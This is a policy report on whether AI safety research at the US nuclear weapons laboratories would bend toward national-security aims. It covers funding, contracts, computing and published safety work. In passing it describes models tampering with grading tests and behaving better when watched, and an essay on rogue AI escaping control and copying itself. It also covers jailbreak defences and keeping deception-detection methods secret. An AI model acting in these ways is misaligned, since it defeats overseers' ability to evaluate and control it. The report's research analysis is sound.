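# Would AI safety research at US nuclear weapons laboratories bend toward national-security missions?

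## What are the weapons laboratories, and what would it mean for research there to bend?

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three US national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and certify their condition. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy that is responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. Some of their scientists work on other subjects, from fusion to cancer drugs, and the laboratories run some of the largest computers in the world. Those computers and the guarded sites make the laboratories plausible hosts for public research into the dangers of AI. The question is whether such research would keep its own purposes there or gradually come to serve the weapons programme.

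### Three laboratories and their owner

The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, so the laboratories' central task is stockpile stewardship, which means using only simulation and experiment to keep the weapons safe and working. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report from the audit office of Congress, scientists compress plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a chain reaction, reproduce the heat and pressure of a detonation with lasers, and check their computer codes against the results of these experiments and data from the old underground tests. GAO already counts AI among the methods NNSA uses to design, certify and assess weapons.

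Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, began in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab* lists designing and producing nuclear weapons as its first roles. The laboratory is the design agency for four of the seven weapon systems the country keeps on alert, and it has committed to making at least 30 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, per year in 2028. Livermore, in California, dates from 1952. It works on the W80-4 and W87-1 warheads and houses the National Ignition Facility, which fuses hydrogen with a laser the size of a large building. Sandia, which has most of its staff in Albuquerque and a smaller site in California, engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons, such as electronics that can survive intense radiation.

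Staff numbers and total budgets in the table come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *2025 Economic Impact on New Mexico*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) and Sandia National Laboratories' published figures for 2025. The two rows on Department of Energy funding come from the department's *Laboratory Tables* (2026). These rows leave out work for other customers, chiefly the Department of Defense, and cover later years, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 totals.

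| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, fiscal year 2025 | 16,487 | 9,340 | 16,320 |
| Total budget, fiscal year 2025 | $5.28 billion | $3.71 billion | $5.77 billion |
| Department of Energy money, 2026 (enacted) | $5.13 billion | $2.65 billion | $3.21 billion |
| Department of Energy money, 2027 (requested) | $6.75 billion | $3.20 billion | $3.98 billion |
| Owners of the operating company | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M | Bechtel, University of California, BWXT, Amentum | Honeywell |

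The government owns the land, buildings and equipment at each laboratory, but a private company hires the staff and runs the site, so a physicist at Los Alamos works for Triad National Security and is not a civil servant. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) describes a division of labour in which the government defines what it needs and pays for it, while the contractor operates the facilities and works with the government on solutions. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the Army wanted scientists it could not easily have recruited itself. NNSA still has a good deal of power. According to its *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*, the agency sets the programme's objectives and, when a contract nears its end, decides whether to extend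 it or invite rival bids. Sandia's current contract runs out in April 2027.

Office of Science laboratories, such as Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, also belong to the government and have contractors, but they answer to the Department of Energy's basic research office. The department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes that office's mission as delivering scientific discoveries and major scientific tools. Designing weapons is not these laboratories' job, though they get a little weapons funding. In fiscal year 2026, weapons funding accounted for $12.5 million of Argonne's $910 million, compared with $4.3 billion of Los Alamos's $5.1 billion.

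### What the research is, and why it might go there

A modern AI model is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model's output is good. Nobody chooses what each weight does, so the people who build a model cannot tell what it will do by reading its weights.

AI safety research tries to find out whether AI systems can cause serious harm, through misuse or by acting against human intentions, and to prevent that harm. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a programming task and the automatic tests that will grade its work. The model can pass by writing a working program or by tampering with the tests. The researchers count how often it tampers, then repeat the trial after telling the model that someone is reading its logs. If it tampers less, that is worrying, because a model that behaves well only when observed will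 look safer in the laboratory than it is.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. For example, researchers might feed a model several thousand statements, half true and half false, and record the numbers that pass through its middle layers each time. They may find that true and false statements produce different patterns. Since the difference could be a coincidence of wording, they then alter the pattern partway through the computation and check whether the model now treats a falsehood as true. If it does, they have found something the model uses. A method like this might one day expose a model that gives one answer while its internal workings point to another.

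An experiment like that requires access to the model's weights, not just a chat window, and enough hardware to run the model repeatedly while recording its internal activity. Few universities have the machines to do this with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but the weapons laboratories do. Livermore's El Capitan can perform about 2.8 billion billion calculations per second and ranked first among the world's supercomputers in late 2025. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build around Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. However, the agency buys these machines mainly for stockpile work, so the laboratories may have little time to spare on them.

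The laboratories' other attraction is security. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, so a company that has spent billions on a model has good reason not to send them to a university campus. Some safety tests are also dangerous to run in the open. Testing whether a model gives real help to someone building a nuclear weapon requires a person who knows the right answer, and few people outside these laboratories do. The laboratories also have systems for handling such material. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data (Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons information). But the same security makes the sites awkward for research that doesn't need it, because an outside academic without a clearance could not log in to the service or check an experiment run there.

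### Four ways in which research can bend

In this report, research bends when the security mission of its host or sponsor changes the research's agenda, openness, findings or use. Any change with that cause counts, whether or not it is a bad one. A laboratory might do well on one of these four aspects and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

*Agenda* means which questions get staff and computing time. A sponsor could test whether it has bent by listing at the outset the questions the programme exists to answer, asking people outside the laboratory to rank them, and comparing that ranking after two or three years with the staff and computing time each question received. If the neglected questions are mostly those of no use to the weapons mission, the agenda has bent. Project titles are a poor guide, because "Trustworthy AI" can cover both a study of whether models deceive their overseers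 and a study of whether a model correctly predicts how plutonium ages.

The laboratories' own plans show how national-security missions pull on the research agenda. For fiscal year 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory made "AI Reasoning" one of five goals for discretionary investment, the money that management can direct most freely. One of the two outcomes it wanted was progress by June 2026 that would position it for NNSA's AI funding, in areas including deterrence, materials discovery and "energy dominance". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* likewise presents AI as support for the NNSA mission, and says the work should be trustworthy, validated and responsibly used. Neither programme began as public AI safety research, so these plans are not evidence of bending, but they do suggest that a new safety group would find its colleagues and its next grant in mission programmes.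 Competition for those colleagues would also be strong, because NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report on cuts to the agency's federal staff.

*Openness* concerns who may see the results. One can measure what share of its results, code and data the group publishes, how late, and with what removed. The reasons for withholding each result matter more than the total withheld, since some secrecy would occur anywhere. A university team that found a reliable way to get nerve-agent instructions out of a model would also keep the details back. The relevant cases are results that an ordinary host would have published and the laboratory did not. Sometimes a reviewer will have blocked publication. Perhaps more often, the authors will have guessed that review would be slow and never submitted the paper, so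 the measurements will not include it.

The question of *findings* is whether researchers can reach an unwelcome conclusion and state it. For example, a safety group might find that a model NNSA has adopted for weapons work hides its own errors. The test is whether the group writes that conclusion down, whether the wording survives review, and whether the group still has its funding a year later. Several years without a finding that embarrassed the sponsor would be a bad sign, but not proof, because there may have been nothing embarrassing to find.

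Federal rules provide one standard for judging whether research bends. The weapons laboratories are among 41 federally funded research and development centers, which contractors run for a sponsoring agency. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) explains that the regulations require such a center to act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to the sponsor. The regulations also treat a long relationship with the sponsor as a way to maintain that independence. There is some sense in this, since an adviser with a secure position is freer to be blunt. But an adviser who has had one main client for eighty years also has a great deal to lose by offending it. The duty is also owed largely to the sponsor, so a laboratory that reports a damning conclusion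 in a classified memorandum has been objective in its findings but not open with the public.

The last form of bending concerns *use*, meaning who applies the results and to what. Suppose researchers locate the internal pattern that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer could strengthen that pattern, but someone else with access to the weights could remove it so that the model would help with weapons design. A test for bending would follow a result for some years to see who adopted it, who funded the next stage, and whether safety researchers elsewhere got it at the same time and on the same terms. Weapons designers can read published research, so a military application of a published method shows little about the host laboratory. It counts as bending when security users get the method first or alone, or when their requirements determine what the group builds next.

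### Political pressure and lost money

Two other problems can look like bending from the outside. One is political pressure unrelated to security. In August 2026, Fischler reported in *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight* (2026) on a spending agreement that would pause a White House plan to overhaul how agencies decide on federal grants. The pause may not last. The block on the budget office's rule depends on the stopgap funding law, according to *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a science-policy bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. If officials used such a rule to deny funding to research they disliked, the harm could be serious, but the weapons mission would not be the cause. Universities might suffer more than Los Alamos, since they depend on grants and the laboratories work under management contracts.

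The other is plain loss of funding. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut the department's biological and environmental research from $39.3 million to $3.6 million at Los Alamos and from $29.4 million to $6.0 million at Livermore. An observer who saw only those two figures might conclude that the weapons laboratories were squeezing out their civilian science. But the Department of Energy tables contain a similar cut at Oak Ridge, an Office of Science laboratory, from $85.0 million to $20.1 million. A reduction of 76% to 91% at all three sites points to a decision in Washington about the field, and not to anything peculiar to a weapons host. (AI may be on the luckier side of that decision: the same request roughly triples the money for advanced computing research at Los Alamos and Livermore, to more than $9 million each.)

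A funding cut can still lead to bending later, if researchers who lose their projects move to weapons work. Under the request, Livermore's departmental funding would rise by 21% while Oak Ridge's would fall by 16%. A Livermore scientist whose project ended would therefore find other work at the laboratory, much of it on weapons, whereas one at Oak Ridge might have to leave. So it is worth checking whether the same field also lost money at laboratories without a weapons mission, and then where its researchers went.

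### Compared with whom?

Each of these tests depends on an assumption about how the research would have gone elsewhere, and no other host is neutral. An AI company has the best access to its own models, but it also has products to sell and findings to keep from competitors. University researchers can usually publish what they like, but without the weights or the processors, they may study small models because those are the ones available. An Office of Science laboratory has large computers and no warheads to design, but it reports to the same cabinet secretary as Livermore. If a group at Livermore published half of its results, its record would be poor compared with a university's but possibly good compared with a company's.

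The comparison also has to be between similar kinds of work. Tests of what AI models know about nuclear weapons go to the weapons laboratories because the tests need secrecy, so simply counting unpublished studies would attribute to the laboratories a secrecy that the subject requires. A fairer comparison would take a project that any of these places could have hosted, such as the true-and-false experiment on a model whose weights are already public, and ask what each host would have done with it.

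## What AI safety research do the weapons laboratories do now?

The three laboratories publish some AI safety research. Most of the public projects are small, use the laboratories' own discretionary money and are presented at ordinary academic conferences. One project closely resembles the true-and-false experiment. Researchers from Livermore and the University of California, San Diego, searched models with public weights for internal patterns that match recognisable ideas, then altered the patterns to see whether the output changed.

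### Livermore's search for concepts inside image models

When an AI model processes an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry of the longer list, or neuron, stands for one idea. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives the example of a picture of a cat, for which separate neurons might respond to fur, pointed ears, paws and whiskers.

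Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 neurons on one layer of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For an original list *v*, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b.

The encoder E produces the long list z, the decoder D converts z into an approximation v̂ of the original v, and b is a constant offset. The function σ keeps only the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to make v̂ as close to v as possible, so the network learns to represent each image with a few informative neurons.

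The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, and many of its neurons turn out to be of little use. To find the useful ones, Kulkarni and colleagues scored every neuron for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they ran a large set of images through the model and recorded how active the neuron was on each. They compared this activity with CLIP's scores for how well each image matched each of 1,197 words and phrases. They labelled the neuron with the word or phrase whose scores most closely matched its activity, and used the closeness of that match as the interpretability score. For steerability, they prompted LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to describe a blank white image in exactly one word, and held the neuron at a fixed high value while LLaVA generated its answer. A neuron labelled "bread" scores well if the answer is "bread" or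 something close in meaning.

Only 19% of the neurons beat the average on both scores, and 36% fell below it on both. Another 20% matched a clear idea but had little influence on the output. These could mislead safety researchers, who might mistake such a neuron for the cause of the model's behaviour. The autoencoder also had neurons for only 28% of 20,000 common English words.

The researchers then added each neuron's two scores together, kept the best 30,000 neurons and deleted the rest. Deletion makes the reconstruction worse, so they added a concept bottleneck, a second small encoder and decoder whose neurons are labelled from the start. The user supplies a list of concepts, and each concept that the autoencoder lacks gets its own neuron. Training adjusts only the new neurons, which should repair the reconstruction, respond to images that CLIP matches to their concepts, and produce a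 signal that the encoder still detects when the reconstructed list is passed through it again. The last goal is meant to ensure that turning a concept up changes what the rest of the model receives.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains over an ordinary autoencoder of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The steerability figure averages gains of 27.5% for one version of LLaVA, 14.0% for another and 2.1% for an image generator. But the published scores for the second LLaVA rise from 0.179 to 0.192 on one test and from 0.177 to 0.189 on the other, a gain of about 7%. Using 7% instead of 14.0% lowers the average steerability gain to about 12%.

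Most of the improvement also seems to come from the deletions. On the first LLaVA, the original neurons averaged 0.198 on one steerability test, and those that were kept averaged 0.263. Removing low-scoring neurons raises the average even if the rest don't change. The new concept neurons averaged 0.231, which lowered the combined average slightly to 0.261. The new module's main contribution is letting researchers choose which concepts are present, but even that is unreliable. Forcing up the neuron for "trees" made LLaVA answer "trees", but doing the same with the neuron for "canine" produced "computer".

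The money came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which a laboratory funds through a charge on its other programmes, and from a Department of Energy early-career award. The San Diego authors also had support from the National Science Foundation and Intel, among others. The team released its code, and CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, accepted the paper for 2026, so this is open research by the usual standards. A university could have done it alone, since the models were public and the training ran on a single Nvidia processor. The project therefore provides little evidence of how Livermore would handle one that needed El Capitan or a company's confidential model weights.

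### The biology experiment at Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a joint study with Los Alamos of how much its model GPT-4o, with voice and vision, could help people do practical laboratory biology. The study would measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Earlier tests had mostly measured uplift through written tasks, such as planning an attack. But someone with a perfect written plan may still lack the practical skill to grow and alter bacteria.

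*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Each volunteer had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, and make them produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. The task took three days, and the researchers then tested for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer. The volunteers worked separately under observation and could make two attempts.

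| | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 5 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Mass spectrometer confirmed proinsulin | 3 | 2 |

These numbers are far too small to show whether the model helped. If it had made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Specialists also gave hints to volunteers who got stuck, so the second-attempt results partly reflect the hints. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the work as a pilot, say it lacked the statistical power for a significant result, and conclude only that the outcome is consistent with uplift. They also found the task too easy to separate the groups well, because people without the AI could mostly do it.

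The observations may be the more useful findings. In an early trial with the voice and video version of ChatGPT, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-only o1 did better, though some volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the point where a novice needs advice about a particular machine could be a good place for a safeguard, such as having the model refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

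The laboratory's publicity made stronger claims than the paper. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a newsletter item published five months earlier, said the findings show ways AI can raise the skills of novices for both beneficial and malicious purposes, but did not mention that the study had ten participants. University press offices exaggerate too, so this is weak evidence that the exaggeration is specific to weapons laboratories.

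Romero-Severson and colleagues do not mention withholding anything, but their paper lacks some expected material. OpenAI had said that experts as well as novices would be tested, but the paper has no expert group. It reports only a few anecdotes from the voice and video trial and includes no transcripts of the conversations with ChatGPT. The transcripts are the most important omission, because Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that watching how people use a model matters more than statistical significance. A reader can't tell whether the material was left out for an ordinary reason, such as the volunteers' privacy or a change of plan when o1 replaced GPT-4o, or because someone decided it was too sensitive.

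The money again came mainly from LDRD, while OpenAI supplied the models and some technical help. As with the autoencoder, other organizations can do this kind of work. The research group Active Site began its own laboratory trial with novices and AI models in mid-2025. Its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks, the hardest measure, but some signs of modest help on individual tasks. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) counted the Los Alamos tests among only a handful of such efforts and called for many more.

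### The Los Alamos risk group and Sandia

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) presented the OpenAI study as an example of the work that a new group, the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG), was meant to encourage. The group was to develop strategies for understanding the benefits of AI, reducing its risks and deploying it securely. OpenAI's announcement, issued the same day, gives the group a milder name, the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group. Nick Generous, who described the group's work in both announcements, is listed on the 2025 biology paper under the laboratory's National Security AI Office and its National Security and Defense Program Office. The paper does not mention AIRTAG. The group may have become part of the newer office, or it may not publish under its own name.

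The National Security AI Office has also produced the laboratories' most direct public discussion of losing control of AI. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a powerful AI outside human control could become a new kind of threat to the state. Deterrence might fail because the prospect of retaliation could not coerce such an AI. They propose monitoring, which would include studying rogue AI on a computer with no outside connections; tighter secrecy about how defenders detect malicious behaviour; and teams ready to respond if an AI escapes control. The paper is a strategy essay with no experiments, and most of it concerns what hostile states and small groups might do with AI.

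Sandia has comparable projects, though no obvious equivalent of AIRTAG. It reports that it and Livermore probed a language model for dangerous biological knowledge in a joint pilot for the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, but the entry is short and gives no results. The pilot is listed in the record of BANYAN, Sandia's institute for generative AI, which NNSA and LDRD fund. The same list includes a February 2025 patent application for a method that checks a model's answers against a store of trusted facts. Another BANYAN project, PARADIGM, studies whether language models become more trustworthy when combined with explicit rules that encode experts' knowledge.

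Most of the other projects at BANYAN, where PARADIGM is based, are weapons projects. According to Sandia National Laboratories, one aims to build large shared models for nuclear deterrence and shorten the decade or more it takes to modernise a weapon. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) reports that the three laboratories have jointly trained a prototype, called Chandler, without moving their raw data between sites. NNSA's weapons simulation programme paid for it. A Sandia researcher who makes language models more reliable therefore works near weapons teams that are eager to use the results.

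### What the publications are about

A sample of eight publications from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of which dangers the laboratories address. The sample came from searching preprints and web pages for the laboratories' names combined with safety-related terms. Three of the eight are the autoencoder work, the biology study and the strategy essay.

Two of the five are about reliability. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025), from Sandia, offers a way to rate how much users should trust an AI system. The other, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) announced in June, is a tool for catching hallucinations in models that describe images. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?*, it detects whether a description is based on the image or relies too heavily on the words the model has already written.

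The remaining three concern protection against attackers. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025), with a Livermore co-author, presents a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. At a 2025 machine-learning conference, Los Alamos National Laboratory researchers presented a way to detect manipulated inputs to models that combine text and images. At another conference that year, Los Alamos researchers presented a method for protecting neural networks from inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes.

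| Main subject | Number | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of models | 3 | Kulkarni and colleagues; *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*; Los Alamos National Laboratory on hallucinations |
| Misuse or attack by adversaries | 4 | Romero-Severson and colleagues; *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*; Los Alamos National Laboratory on manipulated text and images; Los Alamos National Laboratory on altered inputs |
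| Loss of human control | 1 | Generous and colleagues, in part |
| Harm from the government's own AI systems | 0 | None |

At least six of the eight had LDRD money, so the public safety work depends heavily on funds that laboratory managers can redirect.

The zero in the last row deserves less weight. None of the searches looked specifically for harm from government systems, and a paper on that subject might use terms they would miss, such as "accountability" or "civil liberties". The eight papers also don't show how the laboratories divide their effort. A better sample would start from complete lists of their publications. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory posts its accepted papers for the main machine-learning conferences, and its list for one of them, in December 2025, opens with papers on biological molecules, simulations of materials and plasma physics. Counting the papers on such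 lists would show how small a part safety plays in the laboratories' open AI research.

No count of publications can include classified work. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) suggests that when a new AI cyber defense project becomes public, the government has probably made more progress than it is showing. If that holds for AI safety too, the laboratories may know much more about loss of control than one strategy essay implies, but outside researchers would gain nothing from that knowledge.

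### Do security and safety want the same things?

Knowledge of the hazards is the best reason to put safety research in a weapons laboratory. That knowledge made NNSA a natural partner when Anthropic wanted to test its model Claude for nuclear risks, and no university could easily replace it. But this reason applies only to tests that need this knowledge, not to research such as the autoencoder.

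The laboratories also have experience with systems that nobody can fully test. They vouch for warheads without exploding any. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes many of its own applications as "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision could endanger people or cost a great deal, and it wants machine learning with rigorous guarantees for them. The caution should carry over to AI, but much of the method will not. Weapons scientists use well-tested physical theory to predict what should happen inside a warhead, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a language model will do with a new request. Unlike a warhead, a language model may also behave differently when it is being watched.

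Secure computing is a third advantage, and this advantage may grow. Generous and colleagues propose an isolated machine, which would suit an experiment that few people would want to run on a campus network, such as testing whether a model tries to copy itself to other computers. So far, the laboratories' published safety work has made little visible use of secure computing.

An organisation that relies on a language model also has good reason to pay people to find the model's faults. In 2024 Bhavya Kailkhura, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the laboratory that language models were increasingly important to it and its national-security applications, "which is why our AI safety research is critical".

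The same remark also supports the case against. If safety research matters because of the applications, a danger that does not threaten them may not seem to matter much. "Safety" could come to mean only protection from enemies, such as terrorists using chatbots, foreign hackers and rival states. This can happen even to people who take loss of control seriously. Generous and colleagues treat a rogue AI as another hostile actor to be watched and contained, and none of their three responses concerns how to build a model that stays under control. Elsewhere in the essay they propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a supercomputer on which AI agents would look for threats and develop new defence capabilities. A safety researcher might reasonably ask whether running large numbers of autonomous agents on weapons problems is itself one of the risks, but it is hard to see who at the laboratory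 would be rewarded for pressing that question.

Their call to keep detection methods secret is harder to judge. They argue that publishing these methods lets future models learn them from their training data, which they compare to giving an enemy one's war plans. AI companies face this safety concern too, so a laboratory could become less open as much for safety as for security. But if Los Alamos kept a method for detecting deceptive models secret, no outsider could check whether it worked.

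Livermore's earlier work shows that the narrowing is not inevitable. Kailkhura co-authored TrustLLM, a study led by Lehigh University that tested 16 language models for fairness, privacy and ethics as well as safety and truthfulness. None of the models was trustworthy overall, and the best identified stereotypes with only 65% accuracy. But TrustLLM dates from 2024 and was a large collaboration based outside the laboratory. Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that at an exhibition in May 2026, Sandia's staff used "trusted AI" to mean something closer to a product feature, AI that speeds up engineering and decisions while protecting sensitive data.

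On this evidence, security and safety aims coincide when a failure would hurt the government as well as the public. The laboratories have reason to fix a model that invents facts or helps a poisoner, because such a model is bad for everyone. The aims diverge when a system does exactly what its government user wants and somebody else bears the harm. If an agency used a model to choose people for surveillance, research on reliability would make the choices more consistent but would not address whether the agency should be making them. A safety programme at a weapons laboratory would need that question written into its agenda, because researchers in neighbouring programmes have little reason to raise it.

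The autoencoder can serve both safety research and intelligence work. A safety researcher studying a model that screens images for a website could put "weapon" and "toy" on the concept list. If the model blocked a photograph of a child with a water pistol, the researcher could see which concept was active, turn it down and check whether the decision changed. An intelligence analyst could list "missile launcher" and "camouflage net" and use the same procedure to correct a model that searches satellite images. Neither example comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, but their method lets the user choose the concepts. Both users can download the code, so neither has an advantage unless Livermore builds an improved version for the analyst alone.

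## How do money, management and computing time steer research?

Who pays for the next version of Livermore's concept-finding tool will largely determine whether the lab builds it for safety researchers or intelligence analysts. NNSA could get the analysts' version without forbidding anything. If one kind of proposal gets funded in a month and another takes a year and usually fails, scientists learn which kind to write. This kind of steering leaves little evidence for outsiders to find, because nobody gives an order.

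### Who pays

In fiscal year 2025, the latest year with figures for all of the laboratories' sponsors, weapons programmes supplied more than half of each laboratory's funding.

| Share of funding, fiscal year 2025 | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes, including site security | 79% | 69% | 59% |
| Nuclear nonproliferation and counterterrorism | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Department of Energy's Office of Science | 2% | 3% | 2% |
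| Rest of the Department of Energy | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Sponsors outside the department | 4% | 12% | 28% |

The Livermore column comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Sandia column from Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026). For Los Alamos, the table adds the Department of Energy's figures to an estimate of $225 million a year in outside work. That estimate comes from *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), a chart by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a local watchdog group.

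Most of the outside money is not civilian. At Livermore, $380 million of the $448 million in outside money came from the Department of Defense, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico lists the FBI and the CIA among the kinds of customers Los Alamos has. The Office of Science would be the most natural federal sponsor for open AI research, but it funds very little at any of the three laboratories.

These shares can mislead, though, about the pull on AI researchers. NNSA asked for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, 29% more than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Weapons funding at Los Alamos would rise by 39%. But more than 60% of that increase is for plutonium work, including new buildings, and the people hired to cast plutonium are not the ones an AI safety group would recruit. The laboratory's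 weapons computing budget would fall from $308 million to $214 million.

### Money that the laboratory directs itself

LDRD is the main way for a scientist to get funding without going through the large sponsors, and it paid for most of the public safety work described in the previous section. Section 2791 of title 50 of the US Code, which authorises LDRD at the weapons laboratories, sets the fund at 5% to 7% of what the department gives them for national security. At Livermore that implies very roughly $130 million to $180 million in 2026. The law defines LDRD as creative and innovative work that the laboratory's director selects to keep the laboratory strong in defence-related sciences. A companion provision allows weapons money to be used for LDRD only if the projects support the department's national-security missions.

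Scientists write proposals, committees of colleagues and managers rank them, and the director's office then chooses. The department does not design the projects, but its local office has to agree before work starts. Under the department's order on LDRD, a project normally lasts no more than three years and cannot add money to a programme that already has a budget.

The required link to the mission seems fairly loose. Los Alamos National Laboratory publishes a newsletter on LDRD and similar funds at other weapons sites, and labels each item with one or more of three aims: mission agility, technical vitality and workforce development. In the first issue for fiscal year 2026, 11 of 13 items have the "mission agility" label, including a 3D-printing resin that ultraviolet light turns back into liquid and software that monitors the electric grid for faults and cyberattacks. By that standard, an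 interpretability project should easily qualify.

The harder problem is that a research agenda can shift without interference after a project succeeds. An idea needs a large programme to adopt it if it is to last for decades, and most of the large programmes at Los Alamos are weapons programmes. The same newsletter describes the example of proton radiography, which uses high-energy protons to see how materials behave during an explosion. The physicist Chris Morris led the LDRD projects that created the facility more than 25 years ago. It has since run nearly 1,000 experiments, and their data feed the computer models that Los Alamos uses to judge whether weapons still work. This is a successful use of LDRD, and probably close to what Congress had in mind.

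### Outside customers and the yearly grade

A scientist whose LDRD money is running out can look for a sponsor outside the department through a Strategic Partnership Project, formerly called Work for Others. The sponsor normally pays the full cost. The department has to agree that the work suits the laboratory's mission or needs its special facilities, will not interfere with the department's own programmes, and does not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies.

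A foundation or an AI company could pay for open safety research under these rules, but two of the conditions might cause trouble. Private firms already sell evaluations of AI models, so one of them could complain that a laboratory was competing with it. The ban on interference also gives NNSA priority when its programmes and the outside sponsor want the same computer scientist.

NNSA also grades each contractor every year against goals it sets in advance for the weapons programme, other missions, science and site operations. The grade determines how much of an award fee the company receives. For fiscal year 2025, Livermore's contractor earned an "Excellent" rating and about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*. The advocacy group, which follows the laboratory closely,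 singled out Livermore's growing part in plutonium pit production as the most consequential activity in the evaluation.

The fee is about 1.4% of the laboratory's budget and goes to the company, not to research groups. Each percentage point of the score is worth roughly half a million dollars. The contractor's 91% was the lowest score that counts as "Excellent" on the scale federal agencies have long used for award fees, so its managers had reason to care about small differences. Still, a paper on deception in language models would hardly affect the score. The fee probably matters more to senior managers, who decide where to put their best people when a warhead programme is late.

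### An imagined project

This invented case shows how these arrangements could combine. A computer scientist at Livermore wants to know whether language models behave differently when they detect a test. She plans to look for an internal pattern that matches "this is a test", then suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. She will use models with public weights and publish everything.

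No programme office pays for this, so she applies for LDRD. She has to explain on the form how the work supports the mission. She writes, truthfully, that Livermore scientists increasingly rely on language models and need to know when to trust them. A reviewer likes the idea but suggests testing the models on materials science questions, because another group already has a good set. She agrees, since the change strengthens the proposal and she gives up little by making it. The committee funds the project for three years.

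By the third year she has some early results on test-awareness and a method that works on materials questions. An NNSA programme offers to pay for four people to adapt the method to a model that helps weapons engineers. A foundation offers to pay for one person to continue the original study, but its contract will take eight months to arrange and two of her colleagues need salaries by October. She takes the NNSA money and intends to return to the original study later.

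Everyone here behaved reasonably, and the reviewer may have improved the science, but most of the staff no longer work on the original question. The researcher could correctly tell an investigator that nobody had told her what to study. The investigator would find the change only by comparing her first proposal with her work four years later.

### Classified and open computers

Her project also needs computing time. A large computer at a weapons laboratory is on either a classified or an unclassified network. Once it joins a classified network, every user needs a clearance, whatever the subject of their research, and someone has to review any result before it leaves the network.

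Funding largely determines what research the laboratories do. In fiscal year 2026 the three laboratories received about $760 million from NNSA's weapons computing programme and about $22 million from the Office of Science's civilian computing programme, to pay for software and staff as well as machines. Teams from the laboratories propose campaigns of calculations for the largest classified machines, and the weapons computing programme ranks the proposals by their value to the stockpile. GAO found that NNSA's internal plan similarly ranked 46 proposed investments in scientific facilities by how important they are to the mission and how soon they are needed.

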